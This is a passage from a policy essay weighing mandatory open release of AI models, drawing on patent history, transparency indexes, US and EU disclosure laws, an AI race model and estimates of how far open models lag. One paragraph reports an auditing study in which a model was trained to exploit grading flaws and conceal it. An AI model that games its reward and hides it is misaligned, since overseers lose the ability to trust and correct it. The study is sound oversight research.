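Bell continued its research after the decree. Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell built on its own patents less often, but other companies' gains were larger than this loss. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business Bell could still enter. However, Bell had little reason to cut its research budget because it was a monopoly whose regulators allowed it a set return on its investment, a guarantee that AI companies don't have.

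Bell's most famous invention, the transistor, became available earlier, because Bell's managers decided to license it to everyone on standard terms while the lawsuit was still going on. In April 1952 they held a nine-day symposium, including a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory, for more than 100 people from 40 companies. Thirty companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance.

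Citations to patents held by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators rose by 52%. They did not rise much more in 1956, when the royalties fell from 2% to nothing. Watzinger and his co-authors caution against taking the 52% at face value, because no other patents are really comparable. But the timing suggests that predictable access and practical instruction helped other companies more than the final price cut did. A similar rule for AI would cover training code and documentation as well as weights.

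### German patents after the First World War

During the First World War the United States passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American companies use German-owned patents without the owners' consent. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) analysed nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that the licences increased American invention by 20%. They compared areas of chemistry that the licences affected to different degrees, as outlined in an early version of the paper.

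These licences helped a whole national industry catch up with a foreign leader, which is close to what people in countries without large AI companies hope to gain from open models. But the 20% figure measures American invention, so we can't conclude from it that German companies lost their dominance. Even if they lost customers, it would be hard to tell how much the licences contributed, because the war had interrupted German exports and Congress later protected American chemical companies with tariffs.

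Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, even though German inventors had lost control of the licensed patents. They think the true effect could be larger, because the war had already weakened the prospects of the licensed fields. New American competitors may have pushed German companies to invent more. German companies could also see the loss as a result of the war and expect to control their next inventions, whereas companies under a permanent release requirement could not expect this.

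### Patents that courts cancelled

Governments choose which patents to open, so those patents may differ from others in ways that affect later invention. Galasso and Schankerman's *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2014) avoids much of this problem by studying the American court that hears patent appeals. The court assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges are more willing than others to cancel a patent. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on luck, so the study can separate the effect of cancellation from the patent's own qualities.

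Cancelling a patent increased citations of it by 50% on average, about three times the Bell effect. But companies usually go to court over patents that matter to them, so, as Watzinger and colleagues point out, a disputed patent may block more research than an ordinary one.

The whole increase came from small companies building on patents that large companies had lost, which matches the Bell result. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. AI is more like computers than chemicals, so this is mildly encouraging for supporters of a release requirement.

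The lack of any effect in chemicals seems to conflict with the 20% increase after the First World War. The wartime licences may have had more effect because they opened many patents at once, when American chemists were well behind, whereas a court cancels one patent and leaves the rest of the owner's portfolio intact. If so, requiring a laboratory to publish one component of its system might achieve much less than requiring it to publish the whole system.

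Galasso and Schankerman did not measure market dominance. A large company that loses one patent keeps its other patents, factories and customers, so its sales could stay almost the same even if citations to that patent rose sharply.

### Celera's gene data

In the late 1990s a private company, Celera, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. The public project gave its results away, while Celera charged companies for access and restricted how they could share the data. Celera's control over a gene lasted up to two years and ended when the public project sequenced the same gene.

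Only some genes therefore began in the public domain. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that the two sequencing groups used different methods, so each reached some genes first. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this difference to estimate that Celera's restrictions reduced subsequent research and product development by 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the data became free.

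Celera sold access to data that customers could not otherwise see, so its business resembled a closed AI service more than a patent does. A study of gene patents by Sampat and Williams, which Watzinger and his co-authors cite, found no effect on follow-on research. Scientists can read a patented gene sequence in the patent, but Celera restricted its data. That may explain the different results, although patents and contracts differ in other ways. If so, keeping a model secret could obstruct outside researchers more than patenting it would.

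The persistence of the gap matters for rules that require release after a fixed delay. Some researchers who had started working on other genes apparently did not return when Celera's data became free, and people who had moved on to other work might likewise not return after a delayed AI release.

Celera also lost exclusive control of its data without any legal duty to share them, because the public project produced the same information. Governments could try this in AI by paying for open models, as far as their computing budgets allow.

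### France's preference for open-source software

In September 2012 the French prime minister signed Circular 5608, which told government agencies to favour open-source software. ESP Wiki's *Harvard 2019 study on government technology policy effects* describes it as a series of guidelines. The policy was much softer than a release requirement because no supplier had to publish its code, though one that kept its code closed risked losing government sales.

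In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, Nagle (2019) compared France before and after the change with the rest of the EU and with a "synthetic" France, a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar trend before 2012. He found that the policy led to nearly 600,000 additional contributions from France to open-source projects each year. *open source in numbers*, by APELL, a European association of open-source businesses, summarises another of his results as a yearly increase of 0.6% to 5.4% in open-source use.

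Anyone can use the contributed code, including people outside France. The number of contributions is only a rough measure of invention, because a one-line correction counts as much as an important new feature.

The 2012 preference does not seem to have made the French state independent of large foreign suppliers. In 2026 the government issued a broader directive covering operating systems, cloud services and AI platforms for an estimated 2.5 million civil servants. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the directive, describes it as an attempt to displace Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Salesforce. The government would have had less reason to issue it if the 2012 preference had already reduced the state's dependence on those companies.

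### From patents to model weights

Bell's continued dominance of telecommunications is probably the result that applies best to AI. A laboratory whose model comes built into a popular phone or office program has captive customers. Competitors could download its weights and still struggle to reach those customers, just as telephone manufacturers could use Bell's patents but could not connect their telephones. This supports the earlier conclusion that chips, distribution and other complementary assets limit the effect of open weights.

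Start-ups in other industries might do better, but they would lack a protection that Bell's licensees had. The decree kept Bell out of the licensees' markets, so they could build on its inventions without fear of competing with it. None of the release requirements proposed for AI restricts a laboratory in this way. A company that publishes a model can still sell its own legal assistant, coding tool or medical service, probably using a better model that it has not yet published.

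A compulsory patent licence mainly removes the threat of a lawsuit, because the patent's owner has already published a description of the invention. The licensee still has to design a product and learn how to make it. Model weights, by contrast, are secret until their release, but hosting companies can then use them at once. Competition in selling an existing model could therefore arrive much faster than it did after the Bell decree.

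On the other hand, a patent has to explain how the invention works. Model weights alone don't explain this, so releasing them may help competitors less with building the next model. Patents also made enforcement easier, because Congress could print a complete list of Bell's, whereas regulators have no equivalent list of the models that AI companies use internally.

The age of the technology also matters. The Bell patents in the main comparison dated from 1943 on average and had only about four years of protection left in 1956. Other companies still found them useful because the basic components of electronics remained in use for decades. Releasing a closed AI model after a delay may not have the same effect, because newer open models would probably have overtaken it by then.

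The remedies also differed in whether they affected work the owner had yet to do.

| Case | What became available | Effect on the owner's future work | What the owner kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell decree | 7,820 existing patents | Later patents carried reasonable royalties | Western Electric and its guaranteed customers |
| Wartime licences | German-owned chemical patents | None | Factories and expertise in Germany |
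| Court rulings | One patent at a time | None | Other patents and existing customers |
| Celera | Gene data, once the public project had repeated the work | None | Exclusive data on other genes, until the project reached them |
| French preference | No existing product | Closed software was harder to sell to the state | Its code and all other customers |

In most of these cases, the owner had already paid for the research, so compulsory sharing could not affect the decision to fund it. A permanent requirement to release AI models would apply to models that nobody has trained yet, so a company would take it into account before paying for training.

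Watzinger and colleagues discuss what happens in a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit when a government makes companies license all their current and future patents. Followers catch up more easily, and close competition encourages everyone to invest in research. But a company that takes the lead earns high profits for a shorter time, which makes leading less attractive. The Bell decree could do little to discourage investment outside telecommunications, because Bell did not sell in those markets and start-ups kept full patent rights over their own inventions. An AI release requirement would both help followers catch up and make leading less attractive, since a start-up that used published models to reach the frontier would eventually have to publish its own.

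## What open release reveals, and to whom

A competitor can get a working product from a published AI model, while a regulator may learn almost nothing from it about accidents. Buterin expects openness to let outsiders verify what a company sells, but outsiders differ in what they need to know. Users need to know whether they can rely on a model, regulators whether it is safe and lawful, and the public whether it is good for society. Rivals want to know how to match it. The table shows what each group could learn from the four parts of a full release.

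| Group | Weights | Training code | Training data | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | How a fixed copy behaves on their own tasks | Little of direct use | Whether the data include their work or personal details | Intended uses, known faults, and what happens to their inputs |
| Regulators | What the model can do, including without its safeguards | How the developer filtered the data and trained the model | Illegal or copyrighted material | Risk assessments, incidents and internal use |
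| Public | Biases and hidden behaviour, once researchers have looked for them | Whether others can repeat the method | Where a bias or false claim may have come from | Energy use, customers and effects on society |
| Rivals | A working model to run, adapt and imitate | A method to reuse | What to collect | Costs, computing power and plans |

Most users can't make sense of weights and have to wait for a researcher or consumer group to test the model for them. Regulators may gain less from a public release than expected, since a law can let them demand documents and access directly. But published weights let them test a model without asking the developer or revealing which tests they are running.

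Documentation often matters most for the public, because a model's effect on jobs or elections depends on who uses it and for what, and neither the weights nor the training data contain that information.

### What researchers can do with weights

A researcher who pays for a closed service sends it text and gets text back. The developer can change the model, limit her requests or close her account. If she has the weights, she can keep one version and repeat an experiment on it years later. She can also examine the model's internal activity, alter the model to see what changes, and remove its safety training to find out what it could do without that training.

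In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators. They taught a model about supposed flaws in the programs that grade its answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

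One failed team is weak evidence, and the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment can't show how far they would have got with the weights alone. That matters because the developers of the most popular open models keep their data private. Anthropic, which ran the study, never made the model public but gave the teams private access. Outsiders can therefore closely inspect an unpublished model, but only if the developer consents, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

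### What a release leaves hidden

A developer that publishes one model may have a better one that it uses only internally. Outsiders also don't learn from the release what the developer plans to train next or how many chips it has ordered.

People who download a model's weights don't learn the results of the developer's internal tests. They can run their own tests, but they won't know which risks the developer found and tried to remove before release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 companies and found that 12 published tests of what their models could do. Only four had evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorised answers. An outsider would need the training data as well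 as the weights to check this.

Incidents are even harder to track under open release. The operator of a closed service can see how people use it, even if it tells nobody else. Once people run copies on their own machines, the developer can't see what they do either, so openness equalises information only by leaving the developer as uninformed as everyone else. New York's lawmakers anticipated this problem in the agreement under which the governor signed the state's AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the agreement, which lets the original developer's incident report describe the limits of what it knows if an unaffiliated company has modified the model.

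Users may also wonder whether the model they are paying for is the one the developer published. To save money, a host can store the weights less precisely (quantisation), which can make answers worse. A developer can also promote one version and publish another. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 with a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, but the version that earned the ranking was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta published. Published weights help users check for such differences because they can compare a service's answers with those of their own copy. They need many comparisons, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Customers of a closed model can't make this comparison because they have no copy.

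### How open and closed developers score

In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its leading model. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Publishing the weights earns only one point directly.

In the latest edition, from December 2025, companies scored 41 on average, down from 58 in 2024. Scores fell partly because the team made the test harder, introducing 55 new indicators and tightening others. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's own team, notes that Meta published no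 technical report for Llama 4.

The five developers with open weights averaged 50, and the eight closed ones averaged 35. Much of this difference comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The other four open developers averaged 39. IBM and AI21 Labs together averaged 81. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which have been far more influential, averaged 30, which is below the average for closed developers. Writer, which keeps its model closed, scored 72.

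The next table compares those three influential open developers with four large closed ones. Each figure is the share of available points that the group earned, calculated from the scores Wan and colleagues published for each company.

| Subject | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (open) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 6% |
| Size, content and availability of training data | 20% | 0% |
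| Computing power used | 26% | 6% |
| Risks | 13% | 45% |
| Safeguards added after training | 7% | 65% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 57% |
| How people use the model | 0% | 25% |

The open developers disclosed much more about how they built their models, which is what rivals and researchers most want to know. Some of that disclosure comes with the release itself, since nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture. The closed developers disclosed more about risks and safeguards, which matter more to users and regulators.

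Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, and companies that did generally scored higher. The researchers are all based in the United States and may have missed Chinese material, although a Chinese speaker searched for it separately. But the lack of a report can't fully explain the two companies' scores, because Anthropic did not submit one either and scored 46. The index also leaves out non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI, whose OLMo models are among the most open.

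A company's transparency may depend more on who its customers are than on whether it publishes its weights. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product and so have reason to ask questions about it. A company that published its weights only because the law required it would face no such pressure from customers. It would probably disclose about as much as Meta does, unless the law also specified what documentation to provide.

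### Disclosure without publishing weights

Legislators have mostly required that documentation without requiring release of the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. With each new model, they must publish its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law covers open models as well as closed ones, because it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment.

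SB 53 mainly narrows the information gap between developers and the state. A developer must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Publishing weights would reveal none of this information. But the public doesn't see these reports, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries of incidents.

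Rivals learn little from the disclosures SB 53 requires, since developers need not publish their data or training methods and may redact trade secrets if they explain why. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories. The law also protects employees who report dangers to the authorities. This protection may matter more than the fine, because employees know what the company has left out of its disclosures.

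New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, is similar to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes two differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and large developers must file a statement with the state that identifies their owners if they are privately held. Ownership matters to concentration of power, and even a full release of a model would not reveal it. As with SB 53, regulators learn more from the act than users do, and rivals learn little.

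The EU requires model providers to publish a summary of their training content, even for open models. This summary helps authors and the public more than the weights would. Wan and colleagues expect it to improve transparency about training data, the subject on which companies disclose least. Otherwise, they write, the AI Act requires little public disclosure from model providers.

Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. As of December 2025, IBM was the only one of the index's five open developers to have signed it. The others must still obey the law and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

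A proposed federal law would do more for users. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, the Federal Trade Commission would require companies to disclose:

- where their training data came from, and a broad description of its size and content
- whether they collect data from people using the model
- the model's known limitations and its performance on standard tests
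- the computing power used to train and run it

The bill covers models above the same computing threshold as California's, but also any model with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, even if it took less computing to train. It lets companies redact information for security reasons but, unlike SB 53, doesn't list trade secrets as a reason, so rivals might learn more. It doesn't appear to cover models that a company uses only internally.

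H.R. 8094 exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If regulators adopted the Open Source Initiative's definition, few well-known models would qualify, and those that did would already disclose much of what the bill asks for. If regulators required only open weights, Meta and DeepSeek could escape the rules despite their low scores on the index. The exemption would then rest on the assumption that publishing weights makes a developer transparent, which the index shows is often untrue.

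Auditors with the access that the successful teams had in the hidden-objective experiment can learn more than any of these documents would tell them. Whether auditors get that access now depends mainly on developers' goodwill. Only five of the 13 companies in the index named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, and Stanford HAI reports that only IBM gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. SB 53 makes large developers report how far they involved outside evaluators but doesn't require them to involve any. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission request access to a model, including source code, to evaluate it.

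Auditors with access to a developer's data, internal tests and unreleased models can inform a regulator without helping rivals. But the public has to trust the auditors, which may be harder if the developer pays them and controls what they publish. Confidential reports to a government also offer little protection if that government and the developer abuse power together. Published weights let people inspect only the released model, but they can do so without relying on the government or the developer.

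### When rivals know more about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which more information can make a disaster more likely, whereas in the discussion so far it seemed to help everyone except perhaps the developer.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

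A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, since the AI succeeds with probability s and the team gains e if the AI is its own. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

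s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this gives a number above 1, teams choose complete safety.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two are equal when:

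s = Δ / e

The leader's highest safety level that won't tempt the runner-up to overtake is its lead divided by e. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.4. Two teams are therefore dangerous once they know they are well matched.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. The table gives the probability of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas.

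| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is always at least as safe as the alternatives. Sharing knowledge of capabilities increases the danger between bitter rivals, but can reduce it when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row. Adding teams usually increases the danger.

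Rivals need to know how close a developer is to finishing the decisive AI. A published model shows only how far the developer had got when it finished that model, and rivals can already learn much of this by paying for access to a closed model and testing it. The developer's unreleased models, chips and plans would reveal more about its position, but releasing a model doesn't disclose them.

A release is more likely to affect the race by changing teams' capabilities, which the model holds fixed. If the weights and training code help followers catch up, the leader's advantage shrinks, leaving it less room to take safety precautions without being overtaken. The release may also bring more teams into the race.

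On the other hand, a release requirement could reduce enmity, because teams would lose less by coming second if the winner had to share its AI. With two fully informed teams and a μ of 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of disaster from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as a way to build trust. But rivals would have to believe that the winner would comply, which is doubtful if its AI is as powerful as the paper assumes.

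These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes that only one team wins, each team chooses its level of safety once, enmity is equal between all teams, and precautions always slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a page on the forum LessWrong, objects that teams may need some safety for their AI to work well at all, and suggests adding a government regulator to the model. In reality, several companies lead at once, and they keep revising their precautions as they learn about each other.

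If knowledge of rivals' capabilities does encourage risk-taking, confidential reporting has an advantage over publication, because a regulator can check a developer's precautions without showing competitors how far ahead the developer is. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need to agree to slow down together.

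## Whether an open-source requirement speeds or slows progress

A release requirement would speed AI development in one way and slow it in another. Once a model is public, other developers can build on it instead of repeating the work. But a company that will have to publish its next model expects to earn less from it, so it may spend less on training it or not train it at all. Studies of patents and gene data mostly measured how much outsiders gained, because the owners had usually paid for the research before anyone made them share it.

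The answer also depends on whose progress we measure. An open-source requirement could slow the development of models more capable than any built before, while helping followers sooner reach the level that leaders have already reached.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the race model described above, knew of no academic work on this question when he wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). The paper uses "openness" to mean publishing source code promptly and sharing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. It does not list trained weights separately, although they can save other developers far more work than a paper or a program does.

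In the short run, he expected openness to spread existing methods faster, since any number of people can use an algorithm at once. He thought this effect would be small because researchers had already published so much.

Bostrom argues that, over a period long enough for new research, the effect of openness on the speed of progress depends on whether one developer chooses it or a law or norm pushes everyone towards it. A single developer's choice probably speeds progress, because others can use its ideas and still expect to profit from their own. But he also cites an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions can displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

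Under a general rule, every developer expects lower profits. Bostrom gives several reasons why companies would still do research:

- Copying an idea takes time, so its originator has a head start.
- A company has to do original research to keep up with other people's.
- An invention can raise the value of the company's complementary assets. A mining company that finds a way to reach its own difficult ore profits even if competitors copy the method.
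- Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publications build their reputations.

A rule would also reduce duplicated work and the cost of negotiating over patents. Bostrom could not tell whether these gains would outweigh the loss of profit, and called the effect of an imposed rule ambiguous. Today's voluntary releases are weak evidence for a mandate, because Bostrom already expected voluntary releases to help.

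He adds that a rule could slow progress slightly and still leave people better off, because they could use existing products at close to the cost of supplying them. A large slowdown would probably outweigh that benefit.

In the long run, when AI is at or above human level, Bostrom thinks it matters more how close the race is than how fast it moves. If everyone has the same code, a leader that pauses for six months to make its system safe may lose its lead. Openness would also make it less likely that a small group keeps the benefits of AI for itself. But it would make access to computing power and data more important, which favours those who are already rich or powerful, unless a small team wins by adding one last insight to everyone else's published work.

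These concerns apply to code and science. A developer can also be open about capabilities, telling outsiders what its systems can do and what it expects to achieve next, without publishing technical details. Bostrom thinks this helps governments and the public prepare, though it may also intensify the race. He says little about open data.

Several of his short-run and medium-run claims have held up. Existing methods spread quickly after a release, and companies with valuable complementary assets publish models. He also warned that a developer could start open and close later, so a reversible policy is not a credible promise to share. OpenAI, whose openness he described as part of its brand, later kept its best models closed.

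The wish to publish has had less influence than he suggested. The leading closed companies now disclose very little about how they build their models, as the Transparency Index shows. Several companies are close together at the frontier, which resembles the tight race he feared, but openness is unlikely to be the main cause because these companies are so secretive. Nobody has tested his claims about an imposed rule or about superhuman AI.

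### When a release would repay the developer

An example with invented numbers shows how a requirement could affect the decision to train a model. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and stays useful for 12 months. It earns $300 million a month while the developer has exclusive control and $50 million a month once its weights are public. These earnings are what remains after paying for the computing that customers use. If the developer publishes the model after t months, its profit in millions of dollars is:

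profit = 300t + 50 × (12 − t) − 2,000

| Time of release | Earnings over 12 months | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $0.6 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| After 4 months | $1.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| After 5.6 months | $2.0 billion | 0 |
| After 9 months | $2.85 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Never | $3.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

The cost is plausible. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026 (Grogan, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026).

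A company would want each successful model to earn more than it cost, because some projects fail. If one model in five earned nothing, revenue from the other four would have to cover its cost, and the break-even delay would rise from 5.6 to 7.6 months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the closed frontier. This open-model lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. At that lag, customers would have had a comparable open model for about seven weeks before the developer in the example could afford to publish its own. As with the fixed-delay rule discussed earlier, the release may come too late to offer the public much that is new.

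So far the example assumes that open rivals take no income from the developer. Suppose instead that their arrival at month 4 forces the developer to cut its prices, so it earns less each month even though it hasn't published anything.

| Monthly earnings after month 4, if still closed | Profit if the developer never publishes | Break-even release |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.6 billion | 5.6 months |
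| $200 million | $0.8 billion | 6.7 months |
| $150 million | $0.4 billion | 8 months |
| $100 million | 0 | 12 months |
| $50 million | −$0.4 billion | None |

Stronger competition lengthens the delay the developer needs, so its release adds even less to what the public already has. In the last row, publishing after month 4 costs the developer nothing, because by then it has already lost the premium for exclusive control. The model still loses money, but because of competition rather than the requirement.

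Grogan thinks the real market resembles the one in that last row. He argues that open models have reached frontier performance and that training large models no longer gives a company a lasting advantage. If he is right, companies have little exclusive income left for a release requirement to destroy. But his paper is an unreviewed polemic, and the evidence on the lag between open and closed models contradicts its claim of equal performance.

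Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a more moderate account in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They also report fears that cheap open models will turn AI models into commodities, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' margins. That much revenue suggests that many customers still pay extra for the best closed models, so the middle rows of the table seem more realistic than the last one. However, high revenue does not necessarily mean high profit, and customers may still be switching to open models.

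The example also leaves out the benefit of building on other people's releases. If a general requirement let the developer reuse its rivals' work and cut its costs by 20%, to $1.6 billion, the developer would break even after 4 months instead of 5.6. If it saved 30%, it would need only 3.2 months, and its release would arrive before comparable open models. Whether a requirement encourages or discourages investment therefore depends partly on how much sharing can reduce the cost of a frontier model, which nobody appears to have measured.

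### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI calculated the lag between open and closed models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and took the average. For each day, it found the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and measured the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a lenient standard for open models. If Epoch had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months.

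Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By those best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. But the margins of error overlap widely, so the two models might count as equal under the 5% test.

On average, the best open model scored 8 points below the best closed one. Epoch compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Describing the gap as a four-month lag may therefore understate it.

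Epoch gives two more reasons it may have underestimated the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so the comparison leaves some of them out.

The LessWrong forum analysis *how far behind are open models* looks separately at nine public and eight private benchmarks. It marks levels of performance on each, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a level and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached some of them 4.3 months later.

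By this method, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The private figure could be too high, because testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run open models badly. But developers can train for familiar kinds of task without seeing the questions, so the analysts suspect that the gap in everyday work is larger still, though they call this speculation.

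Results also differ by skill. The four-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities mentioned earlier is an estimate by AISI, the British government's AI security institute, from its tests of GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a later cyber index. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

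The most recent overall comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

| Source | What it measures | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
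| *how far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | December 2026 | About 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

These estimates do not show a clear trend, since the general lag appears to have grown while AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk. The lag may soon grow for reasons that have little to do with open release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American laboratories have strengthened their defences against distillation. Raschka's later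 figure of 93 days suggests that the best Chinese model has not yet fallen that far behind on his measure.

All these figures measure how old closed models were when open ones matched them. A legislator would want to know how long today's closed models will keep their lead, but nobody can measure that until open models catch up.

In the break-even example, a delayed release requirement looks better if the true lag is long. If open rivals take four months to catch up, a release after 5.6 months adds little. If they take eight to ten months, as the private benchmarks suggest, the same release would give the public a model two to four months ahead of any other open one, and the developer would keep its full income for longer.

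### What other developers do with released models

Developers adapt open models in large numbers. By August 2025, they had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models, according to AI Frontiers. These figures show that a release saves people from training their own model. They don't show that it leads to better frontier models, because they count a version that runs on a cheaper computer the same as one with a new training method.

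Estimates of training compute show that a developer can nearly match an earlier leading model with far less computing power. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, which had come out almost six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

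Published research probably accounts for part of this saving. Grogan describes how DeepSeek reduced its costs by using only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token and less precise arithmetic. Some of these techniques came from American researchers, and DeepSeek then published its own methods for anyone to use. But better chips, distillation of closed models and ordinary engineering also make it cheaper to follow the leading developers, and the figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

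When openness is voluntary, a closed frontier laboratory can learn from every open model and paper without publishing anything in return, so open developers may be helping the leaders stay ahead. An open-source requirement would make the leaders contribute too, especially if it covered training code as well as weights.

Followers could gain from weights alone, because they could run, fine-tune or distil them without paying for access or getting past a company's defences. An open-source requirement might therefore reduce how far followers lag behind the leading developers, even if the leaders advanced no faster.

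### Why some companies publish and others hold back

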